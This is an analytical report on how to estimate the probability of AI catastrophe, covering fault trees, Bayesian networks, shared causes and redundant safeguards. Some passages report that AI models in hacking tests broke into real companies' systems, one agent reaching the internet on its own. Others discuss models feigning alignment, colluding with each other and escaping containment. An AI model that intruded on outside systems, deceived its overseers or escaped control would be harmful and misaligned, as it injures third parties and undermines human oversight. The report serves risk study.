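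Adding the probabilities works when the pathways exclude one another, or when they are roughly independent and the total is small. If they overlap heavily, even a small sum can be much too high. With the reduced inputs, the true risk could be as low as 2%, a third of the sum, if the smaller dangers arose only in worlds that takeover would ruin.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, splits the existential risk in each century into biological risk and all other risk. He adds the two by assuming, for simplicity, that both kinds of catastrophe will not occur in the same century. This assumption barely changes the total at the levels of risk he considers. If biological risk is 2% and all other risk is 18%, the sum is 20%, while the product rule gives 19.6%.

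Adding also works well over short periods. Suppose the pathways in the running example are independent and each one's risk stays the same every year from now to 2100, about 74 years. Takeover then has a yearly risk of about 0.30%, the seizure of power 0.22%, misuse and war 0.14% each, and gradual loss of influence 0.07%. These add up to roughly 0.87% a year. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for all 74 years is then about 52%, almost exactly what the product rule gave. It is therefore reasonable to add the risks across pathways within a year, then multiply the yearly probabilities of avoiding catastrophe.

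### A tree that mixes "and" with "or"

Most pathways contain several steps, some of which can happen in more than one way. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) give a compact example with four junctions. Their subject is transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people can.

The first junction is whether transformative AI arrives within the chosen period, with probability p₁. If it does, AI takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. If that happens, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. Even if they don't, the AI may be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change or when it modifies itself, which has probability p₄. Each probability is conditional on the path that leads to it. Two of the paths end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

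P(failure) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Each term multiplies the steps of one path. Adding the two terms is exact because the AI's goals start out bad in one path and good in the other, so no future can follow both. If all four probabilities are 50%, the first path has a 12.5% probability and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Leaving out the factor (1 − p₃) would give 25%, because the second term would then also include futures in which the AI's goals were bad from the start.

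The formula can also be written as p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]. This form shows that arrival and takeover are both necessary, and that either kind of bad goal is then enough.

Growiec and Prettner chose several sets of inputs to match well-known people's overall estimates of the probability of doom, but they warn readers not to attribute the individual inputs to those people.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | It arrives but doesn't take over | It takes over and people flourish | Failure |
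|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The second and third rows give nearly the same chance of failure but rest on very different beliefs. In the second row, safety comes mostly from people staying in charge, while in the third, people usually lose control and are usually better off for it. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about economic growth, which they expect to explode only if AI takes over. Two forecasters who agree on 20% could still disagree completely about which policies would help.

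In their tree, Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI never arrives or never takes over, and that disaster is certain once an AI with bad goals is in charge. They acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk should be higher than their formula gives.

A forecaster who adds their result to a longer list could also easily count one danger twice. Their definition of takeover includes cases where people voluntarily hand over decisions to keep up with competitors, so their formula covers both the first and last pathways in the running example. If the forecaster used the 19% result (18.75% before rounding) for those two together and kept the other three, the chance of success under independence would be 0.8125 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 56%. Multiplying by another 0.95 for gradual loss of influence would count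 that pathway twice.

### Fault trees

Engineers have drawn trees of this kind since the mid-twentieth century. An event tree, like Growiec and Prettner's, starts from an initial event and branches forward to the possible results. A fault tree, like Critch and Russell's, works backwards from the disaster.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, applies a fault tree to the case of an AI that repeatedly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people, and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Six conditions must hold together at the top of the tree:

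- superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- somebody builds the first self-improving AI;
- containment fails;
- people fail to make its goals safe;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Several of the conditions then divide into alternatives. For example, the first self-improving AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation requires three steps: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital form, and running the simulation. Many branches also include an "other" entry for any remainder in that part of the tree.

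Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Their diagram still shows questions that a single number would hide, such as whether safe goals require several measures together or only one that works. They weren't sure, so they labelled some gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility.

Suppose four safety measures each have an independent 30% chance of failing. If all four must work, the chance of unsafe goals is 1 − 0.70⁴, or 76%. If any one is enough, the chance is 0.30⁴, or 0.8%. Someone who thought the two structures equally likely would put it at about 38%. Settling which structure is right would matter more than any realistic change to the 30%.

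The paper's account of containment shows how easy it is to confuse AND and OR gates. It describes containment as failing if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, which is an OR gate. The next sentence restates this as the AI becoming superintelligent and then escaping containment, which is an AND gate. The AND gate fits the paper's definition better, since either safeguard alone would prevent the AI from gaining its advantage.

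Barrett and Baum also connect the tree to possible interventions, such as boards that review risky research. A board might find it easier to prevent projects to copy parts of the human brain, which could need large dedicated teams, than to prevent an AI from emerging from existing networks. Because the diagram includes arrows for these effects, it could help people choose what to do once it has numbers.

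The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project has a similar aim on a larger scale. It connects disputed questions about AI in a single model that multiplies some probabilities and adds others.

### Bayesian networks and recent software

A Bayesian network is more flexible than a plain fault tree, which has difficulty with a cause that affects several branches. In the network's diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one event has no direct influence on another, and these omissions keep the number of inputs manageable. Analysts can also update the network's results when they get new evidence about any event in it.

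SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built some of the most detailed models so far. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a Bayesian network that includes parts of fault trees. They developed it for cyberattacks but hope to apply it to biological weapons and loss of control too. The model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

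Besides AND and OR, they use a third gate, CHOICE, for alternatives where choosing one rules out the others. An attacker might smuggle out stolen data through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. Suppose 60% of attackers choose the first route and succeed half the time, while 40% choose the second and succeed 30% of the time. The overall chance of success is the weighted average, 42%. An OR gate would give 65%, because it lets every attacker try both routes.

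Murray and colleagues also warn against combining the totals of two routes that share a step. Suppose both routes need the same piece of malicious software, which has a 50% chance of working, and each then needs a step of its own with a 60% chance. Each route has a 30% chance overall. Treating the routes as independent gives a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, which is impossible because both depend on software that has only a 50% chance of working. Counting the shared step once gives the correct figure of 0.50 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.40), or 42%. Someone estimating existential risk could make the same mistake by treating two stories of AI takeover as independent when both require the same technical breakthrough.

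Experts give a range for each input to these models. The software draws a value for every input from these ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, and mixing experts within a draw would lose that pattern.

Murray and colleagues make two simplifications that would matter a lot in an estimate of catastrophe. They don't claim to have included every route, but they set the "leak" (the usual allowance for causes outside the model) to zero. They also don't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people.

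That second omission can bias the answer. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with 100 attackers who each have a 1% chance of success and one with 1,000 attackers who each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 in the first world and 100 in the second, so the average is 50.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers (550) by the average chance of success (5.5%) gives only about 30.

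Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven. The results are in dollars of yearly damage, so they can't supply the 10% for mass death in the running example. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

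The field is still working out how much detail is worthwhile. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts. They write that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malicious software will probably be good at avoiding detection too. Modelling these links takes much more work as inputs are added, because the number of pairs to consider rises from ten with five inputs to forty-five with ten.

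A basic Bayesian network can't directly represent a loop, such as two countries whose fear of each other keeps speeding up a race, because its arrows can't lead back to where they started. Most current models also describe a single point in time and leave out how attackers and defenders adapt. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that such poor data justified more complicated models, because the extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

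Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. If the results agree, that is some reason for confidence, and if they don't, the difference helps identify the assumption responsible. For a list as short as the running example, a careful set of conditional questions will probably work as well as a network for estimating the total. A network is more useful for estimating how preventing one disaster would affect the others.

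### Risk that builds up over the years

A small yearly risk can become a large one. If failure has a constant 1% chance each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance of success after 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. In general, for a risk of r in each period over N periods,

S = (1 − r)ᴺ

Thorstad calls r the period risk and 1 − S the cumulative risk, and he shows how misleading it can be to confuse them. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years, existential risk could be no more than about two in a million per century. Most people who study these risks think the current risk is far higher than that.

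With any constant risk above zero, failure is certain eventually. At 1% a year, it takes about a hundred years on average. Long-term success is possible only if the risk falls fast enough, and Growiec and Prettner allow for this by letting the risk vary with time. The chance of lasting success depends on the total risk accumulated over time. Suppose the risk starts at 2% a year and falls steadily, halving every decade. The total never exceeds about 0.29, so the chance of lasting success is e^(−0.29), or about 75%. If the risk stayed at 2%, the chance of success would fall to 36% after 50 years and keep falling.

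Uncertainty about the rate also changes the answer. Suppose the yearly risk is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The average is 1%, so it may seem that the chance of success after 50 years should again be 60.5%. It is actually

S = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98⁵⁰ = 68.2%

The correct method is to calculate survival at each rate and then average the results, rather than averaging the rates first.

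| Years | Success at a known 1% a year | Success if the rate is 0% or 2% | Risk in the next year if the rate is 0% or 2% and nothing has failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 68.2% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 13% | 51% | 0.03% |

The last column explains the difference. Each year without failure is evidence that the rate is 0%. After 50 such years, the probability that the rate is 0% has risen from 50% to 73%, so the expected risk for the following year has nearly halved. In the long run, the chance of success falls toward 50%, the initial probability that the rate is 0%.

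This depends on the rate being the same every year. If the rate were redrawn each year, with 0% and 2% equally likely, a safe year would give no information about the next, and the chance of success after 50 years would be 60.5% after all. Real AI risk probably lies between these cases. Some of what determines it, such as how hard alignment is, may be fixed but not yet known. But AI systems keep changing, so several safe years with weak systems are only slight evidence that strong ones will be safe.

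A forecaster must also avoid counting time twice. The inputs in the running example already cover the whole period up to 2100, so treating their combined 47.7% as a yearly or per-decade risk would wrongly make failure look almost certain.

### One AGI project after another

The same arithmetic applies to a series of AGI projects. A LessWrong contributor estimates the danger from the first project by multiplying four conditional probabilities.

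| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| The AGI pursues goals in a way that gives it a motive to take over if it is misaligned | 35% |
| Its developers fail to align it | 25% |
| It gains access to resources in the real world | 75% |
| It is powerful enough to cause catastrophe | 80% |

The product is 5.25%. He also tries much more pessimistic inputs of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, which give about 45%. Even then, humanity is more likely than not to survive the first project.

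There will probably be more than one project, however. If six independent projects each carry the same 5.25% risk, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9475⁶, or 27.6%. If the projects are not independent, the Fréchet bounds on that chance are 5.25%, if all six end in catastrophe in the same futures, and 31.5%, if no two do so in the same future.

The contributor's overall estimate is about 25%, which he doesn't reach by assuming six projects. He expects a very large number of AGIs, and if fifty independent projects each carried the full 5.25%, the chance of catastrophe would be 93%. His estimate is much lower for two reasons. First, he thinks the outcomes are highly correlated, so a world that gets through the first project is likely to get through the next few. Second, he expects later projects to be safer, mainly because developers will get better at alignment, through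 practice and help from aligned AGIs, and at monitoring their systems. He also expects AGIs to become slightly more likely to pursue goals in the dangerous way, but not enough to cancel those gains.

His estimate is a judgement, but simple arithmetic shows that it is plausible. Suppose the first project carries a 5.25% risk, each later project carries four-fifths of the risk of the one before, and the projects are otherwise independent. The tenth project then has a risk of about 0.7%, and the total chance of catastrophe is 23% even if the series never ends. If each project carried nine-tenths of the previous risk, the total would be about 41%. How quickly developers improve therefore matters at least as much as how dangerous the first project is. The rate of improvement could also differ between developers. The contributor thinks that a laboratory which has aligned one AGI will be better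 placed to align the next, and that much of the later danger comes from less cautious groups that catch up with it.

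## What shared causes do to the total

The product rule put the chance of success in the running example at 52.3% by assuming that the five pathways are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. A government that can keep companies from deploying dangerous AI systems can probably also stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and a government too weak to do one would probably fail at both. Good government is therefore a shared cause, a condition that changes the probability of several pathways at once.

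Shared causes can raise or lower the estimate of success. If success requires several things, such as avoiding each pathway to catastrophe, a cause that makes them all easier raises the chance of success above the product of their separate probabilities. A cause that weakens several safeguards at once raises the chance of failure when failure requires all of them to break.

### Why the product is too low

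Suppose the world is competent with probability w. A competent world clears two hurdles with probabilities g₁ and g₂, and any other world clears them with probabilities b₁ and b₂. Within each kind of world, the hurdles are independent. The true chance of clearing both is

w g₁g₂ + (1 − w) b₁b₂

Someone who ignores the shared cause averages each hurdle over the two kinds of world and then multiplies:

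[w g₁ + (1 − w) b₁] × [w g₂ + (1 − w) b₂]

Subtracting this product from the true chance leaves

w(1 − w)(g₁ − b₁)(g₂ − b₂)

If competence makes both hurdles easier to clear, multiplying their average chances gives too low an estimate of success. For example, if competent and incompetent worlds are equally likely, and the chance of clearing each hurdle is 90% in a competent world and 50% in an incompetent one, each hurdle averages 70%. The product is 49%, but the true chance of clearing both is 53%.

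The result extends to any number of hurdles. Clearing the first two can be treated as a single hurdle, which is also easier in a competent world, so the same argument applies to the third and to each further hurdle. The result also holds for more than two kinds of world, if they can be ranked so that no hurdle is harder in a higher-ranked world. The arithmetic is the same whether the state of the world is still undecided or already settled but unknown to the forecaster. For example, the difficulty of alignment may already be fixed, but it still works as a shared cause for anyone unsure of it.

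In the running example, suppose there is a 50% chance of a competent world, where each risk is a fifth of its average. In any other world each risk is 1.8 times its average, so the stand-alone figures stay the same. Takeover, for instance, has a probability of 4% in a competent world and 36% otherwise, which averages 20%. Multiplying within each kind of world gives

Competent: 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 88.5%

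Otherwise: 0.64 × 0.73 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.91 = 28.6%

The average is 58.6%, about six points above the product rule's 52.3%.

In the same model, the probability of each catastrophe, given that the earlier ones on the list were avoided, tends to fall further down the list, because each avoided catastrophe is evidence that the world is competent.

| Pathway | Stand-alone | Given that the world avoids those above | Chance that the world is competent if it avoids this one too |
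|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse causes mass death | 10% | 10% | 54% |
| A race leads to catastrophic war | 10% | 9.3% | 59% |
| Misaligned AI takes control | 20% | 17.2% | 68% |
| A small group seizes power | 15% | 10.6% | 74% |
| People gradually lose their influence | 5% | 3.1% | 76% |

The imaginary forecaster's earlier conditional answers put success at 57.4%. Someone who believed in a slightly weaker shared cause than this one would give roughly the same answers.

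A correction of six points is modest, and a stronger shared cause would not add much. If a competent world had no risk at all and every other world had double the average, success would still be only 62%. The correction becomes enormous when the hurdles are harder. Suppose there are five and the world clears each of them half the time on average. The product is 3.1%. But if there is a 25% chance of a world that clears each hurdle with a probability of 95%, and otherwise the probability is 35%, each hurdle still averages 50% and the true chance of success is

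0.25 × 0.95⁵ + 0.75 × 0.35⁵ = 19.7%

| Hurdles, each cleared half the time | Product rule | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.0% |

Assuming independence therefore distorts pessimists' estimates the most. With ten hurdles, the product rule understates the chance of success by a factor of about 150. Even with five hurdles, competent worlds account for 98% of successful futures, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely a competent world is.

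### Soares on competence

Soares anticipated this objection. He had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he imagined a reader accusing him of the reverse error by multiplying the lowish chances that several correlated things go right. He agreed that if humanity can solve one of the problems, that is evidence it can solve the others, so listing more problems can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

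That floor is exact only if a competent world is certain to clear every hurdle. In the example above, the chance of a competent world is 25%, but the chance of success falls to 15% with ten hurdles and 9% with twenty, because a competent world still has a small chance of failing each one. This decline is much slower than under the product rule.

Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks a competent world is unlikely. His main evidence is the American response to COVID. By his account, the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use it. He also thinks most work on technical alignment doesn't engage with the problems that look lethal to him. Given how people responded to the pandemic, he calls it wishful thinking to expect an AI accident to make them take the danger seriously. He says shocks leave the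 world in an even stranger state rather than the one people hoped for.

His argument had about fifteen requirements. If a competent world had a 99% chance of meeting each one, it would have an 86% chance of meeting all fifteen. For the total chance of survival to be below 10%, the chance of a competent world must then be below about 12%, even if every other world is doomed. If the chance of meeting each requirement is 95%, the limit is about 22%. So "over 90%" requires only one pessimistic judgement, that the odds against a competent world are at least several to one, rather than fifteen separate ones.

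That judgement seems less secure to me than the length of the list suggests, and the pandemic can't carry it alone.

It shows how one country handled one emergency that didn't involve AI. Carlsmith gives the opposite example of nuclear power, where fairly small accidents led to heavy restrictions. RAB, a commenter, also complained that the model leaves out the possibility of a warning followed by a huge effort to avert disaster. In this report's terms, such a warning might make an incompetent world competent partway through. Soares gives examples of shocks that didn't have this effect, but doesn't estimate how often shocks do.

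Evidence matters here to the extent that it is more likely in one kind of world than in the other. In the five-hurdle example, the chance of a competent world is 25%. An observation three times as likely in an incompetent world lowers that chance to 10% and the chance of success from 19.7% to 8.2%. An observation three times as likely in a competent world raises the two chances to 50% and 39%. The most useful observations concern tasks that resemble the hurdles, such as whether developers find faults before anyone gets hurt, tell each other about them, and accept burdensome limits when a rival hasn't. It would also help to know whether the same institutions do well at technical and political tasks. Soares suspects that technical people see the problems in their own field and assume policy will make up for them, while policy people assume technical work will make up for the problems in theirs.

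Competence also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. If a competent world means one that clears the hurdles, its probability is the same as the probability of success, and no evidence about it is available in advance.

### One contractor, several developers

Some evidence of this kind arrived in 2026, when AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that on 5 August Meta blamed its model's breach on a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent company that tests models' hacking abilities. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had made three intrusions in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular also ran those tests and traced the intrusions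 to the same security issues as the incidents at other developers.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a single test scenario in which a fictional company happened to share a name with a real internet domain, and the models had internet access by mistake. Some models thought the real organisation was part of the exercise. Irregular says this occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

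Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the intrusions reported in turn for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were largely one problem at one supplier, Irregular, rather than four developers losing control of four models. This makes a large difference to someone using the incidents to judge the industry's competence. Suppose such an incident is three times as likely if the industry is careless as if it is careful, and the observer starts with even odds. Four independent incidents would raise the probability of carelessness to 99%, but a single one would raise it only to 75%. A forecaster who had counted testing at each developer as a separate safeguard would have made a similar mistake, since one error at Irregular affected all four.

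The claim that these incidents share a single cause may be too strong. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that Irregular's account covers only one of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed. OpenAI attributes some of its incidents to Irregular's misconfiguration, but others happened in a British government test that deliberately gave models internet access. In OpenAI's best-known case, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, an agent reached the internet on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

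The companies' responses are also evidence about competence, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found its incidents by reviewing its own tests, and it urges other developers to do the same. CBS News adds that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs and followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which means Anthropic learned from a rival's accident within days. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google didn't think its incidents warranted public disclosure because they had done the affected companies no harm. Irregular had told the developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed anything publicly. These responses are weak evidence of how the same people would behave in an emergency with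 far more at stake.

### Redundant safeguards

A shared cause has the opposite effect on redundant layers, such as the four survival stories, because failure requires all of them to break. By the same inequality, if one condition makes every layer more likely to break, the chance that they all break is higher than the product of their individual chances of breaking.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much correlation between failures can change the total risk. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are far safer than that if their failures are independent, leaving a risk of one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is 10%, because nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

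Reality is probably in between, but it may still be far from independence. Suppose there is a 5% chance of conditions in which each technique fails 90% of the time, and otherwise each fails about 5.8% of the time, which keeps the average at 10%. All ten then fail together 1.7% of the time.

Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques to find out how far they might fail together. Three train a system on feedback about its answers: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the feedback comes from a less capable supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but pursues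 no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

They checked each technique against seven failure modes, conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of safety, which Dung and Mai call the safety tax;
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
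- systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment);
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- what a system learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table gives their results, where "yes" means that the failure mode applies.

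| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
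| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three feedback techniques are cheap and share nearly all their failure modes, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those problems but cost much more, so a company that fears falling behind may not use them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because the only failure mode in the table that clearly applies to both is dangerous generalisation, which applies to every technique except Scientist AI.

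Several of the table's entries conflict with the paper's text. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has "no" for both. High capability is also a failure mode of Scientist AI according to the text, where the table has "unclear". For representation engineering, the table matches the detailed analysis but not the later discussion, in which the safety tax is moderate and dangerous generalisation doesn't apply. The entries for iterated amplification matter most, because following the text would raise its count from two failure modes to four and weaken the claim that it has among the fewest.

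Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain, and their lists as incomplete. The lists leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may be promising layers because they work so differently from the listed techniques. A "yes" also doesn't indicate how likely a failure mode is. Two techniques could share six failure modes that hardly ever occur, or one that is nearly certain. The comparison is a good guide to where to look for common weaknesses, but nobody can calculate a joint risk from it.

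It does support their advice to value a technique partly for failing at different times from the others. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. Adding an independent layer that fails 20% of the time cuts the risk of both failing to 2%. Adding a layer that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, cuts that risk to just 5%.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. A reactor may have several backup pumps, but a single flood or maintenance error can disable them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 reactor safety study. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1989) set out methods in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

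The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into two kinds, those that affect it alone and those from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains the main assumption, that the common cause disables every component in the group whenever it occurs. If p is the chance that one component fails and β is the fraction of its failures that come from the common cause, the chance that all n components fail is approximately

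βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

PTC's version drops the second term, which is usually tiny. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause. The chance that both fail is 0.1% from the common cause plus 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, from separate failures. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% it would be if all failures were independent. A third pump would reduce the total only to about 0.1%, because the common cause would disable that pump too.

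ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives an example of two redundant computer disks with a β of 8%. The chance of losing both within a year is 0.16%, compared with 0.03% if one ignores the common cause. Even with a small β, shared causes can therefore account for most of the chance that every layer fails, and their share grows with the number of layers. The next table applies the formula to Dung and Mai's ten techniques.

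| Fraction of each technique's failures that come from a common cause | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 |

Anyone who claims a risk of one in ten billion from ten such layers has to believe that almost none of their failures have a common cause. For AI there is no record of failures from which to measure β, but a forecaster can reason about it by asking what fraction of the ways a given safeguard might fail would also defeat the others.

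The assumption that a common cause disables everything is crude, since a flood may spare one pump. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the US regulator's plant risk models use a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which gives separate fractions for events that disable one component, two, three and so on. Without data on AI safeguards, the extra fractions for them would mostly be guesses.

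A single estimate of success can contain both effects. Suppose there are two pathways, each blocked by two layers, and each layer fails 30% of the time on average. If everything is independent, each pathway gets through 9% of the time and success is 0.91², or 82.8%. Now suppose the failure rate of every layer is 10% in a competent world and 50% otherwise, with even odds. Each pathway gets through 1% or 25% of the time, an average of 13%. The chance of success is

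½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.75² = 77.1%

The shared cause lowers the chance of success, even though success requires avoiding both pathways. Correlation between the layers raises each pathway's risk from 9% to 13%. Correlation between the pathways offsets a little of this, so the chance of success is slightly higher than the 75.7% that two independent risks of 13% would give. The rule that a shared cause makes the product of the pathways' success probabilities too low holds only when the risk of each pathway is already correct.

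### When lowering one risk raises another

Some conditions make one hurdle easier and another harder. One of the differences in the two-hurdle formula is then negative, so the true chance of success is below the product.

Delaying advanced AI, for example, could reduce accidents by allowing more time for research and testing, but it could also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as a war or a pandemic that safe AI might have helped to prevent. Suppose a delay has a 50% chance of happening. With a delay, accidents have a 10% probability and the other dangers 30%. Without one, the figures are reversed. Each risk averages 20%, so the product rule gives a probability of success of 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%, but the actual probability is 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, whether or not the delay happens.

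That correction is tiny, and negative dependence usually matters more for choosing a policy than for estimating the total. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 12%. The delay would improve the overall chance of success only if it added less than about 0.95% a year in other risks. If the estimate stops at a fixed date such as 2100, the delay doesn't lengthen the period, so it adds risk only to the extent that safe AI would have reduced the other dangers during those ten years.

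Irregular faced a version of this trade-off. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access may not show what a model could help them do, but allowing access makes the test itself more likely to cause harm.

Negative dependence helps redundant layers because it makes them less likely to fail together. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time would both fail 1% of the time if their failures were independent, and never if each layer always worked when the other failed. Dung and Mai's comparison includes a partial example, in which pressure to cut costs would defeat Scientist AI but leave RLHF in place, while early deception would threaten RLHF but not Scientist AI.

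### Averaging over the states of the world

A forecaster can allow for shared causes by naming the most important ones, estimating the chance of success in each possible state, and averaging the results. A cause belongs on the list only if it would noticeably change the probability of at least two pathways. Forecasters should also be able, in principle, to recognise it before the outcome. One example is whether governments can enforce limits on AI companies.

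The states must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Two causes, each with two possibilities, give four states, as in this imaginary forecast.

| State | Probability | Success in that state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent world, easy alignment | 25% | 92% | 23% |
| Competent world, hard alignment | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| Incompetent world, easy alignment | 25% | 60% | 15% |
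| Incompetent world, hard alignment | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

The forecaster fills in the third column by estimating each pathway's risk within a state, allowing for any layers that might fail together there, and multiplying the chances of avoiding each pathway. Averaging the risks over the states before multiplying would ignore the shared causes and reduce the calculation to the product rule.

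The forecaster should then average each pathway's risk over the four states and compare the result with the stand-alone figure. If the average for takeover is 30% and the original answer was 20%, at least one of the two needs to change. The forecaster should also consider whether, within a single state, learning that the world had escaped one pathway would still change the odds of another. If it would, the forecaster can use conditional probabilities within that state or add another cause. Each new cause with two possibilities doubles the number of states, so five causes would require 32 states, and few people could give a meaningful separate estimate for each.

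## Which inputs move the answer most

Few forecasters have time to research every input properly, so they need to know which errors would change the answer most. Let sᵢ be the chance of avoiding pathway i, and S the product of all these chances. If the other factors stay fixed,

change in S = (S ÷ sᵢ) × change in sᵢ

S ÷ sᵢ is the product of the other factors, so the formula is exact for changes of any size. Raising any pathway's chance of avoidance by a twentieth of its value raises S by a twentieth too. A given change in percentage points affects S most where the chance of avoidance is lowest, because it is a larger share of a smaller number.

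The table applies this to the running example, in which five independent pathways leave a 52.3% chance of success.

| Pathway | Risk | Points of success gained per point of risk removed | Success if the risk is half as large | Success if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | 20% | 0.65 | 58.9% | 39.2% |
| A small group seizes power | 15% | 0.62 | 56.9% | 43.1% |
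| Misuse causes mass death | 10% | 0.58 | 55.2% | 46.5% |
| A race leads to catastrophic war | 10% | 0.58 | 55.2% | 46.5% |
| People gradually lose their influence | 5% | 0.55 | 53.7% | 49.6% |
| All five at once | | | 73.3% | 24.2% |

The third column hardly varies, so an input's effect on the answer depends mostly on how many points it could be wrong by. If the forecaster could be off by a factor of two on any input, takeover deserves the most attention because it is the largest risk.

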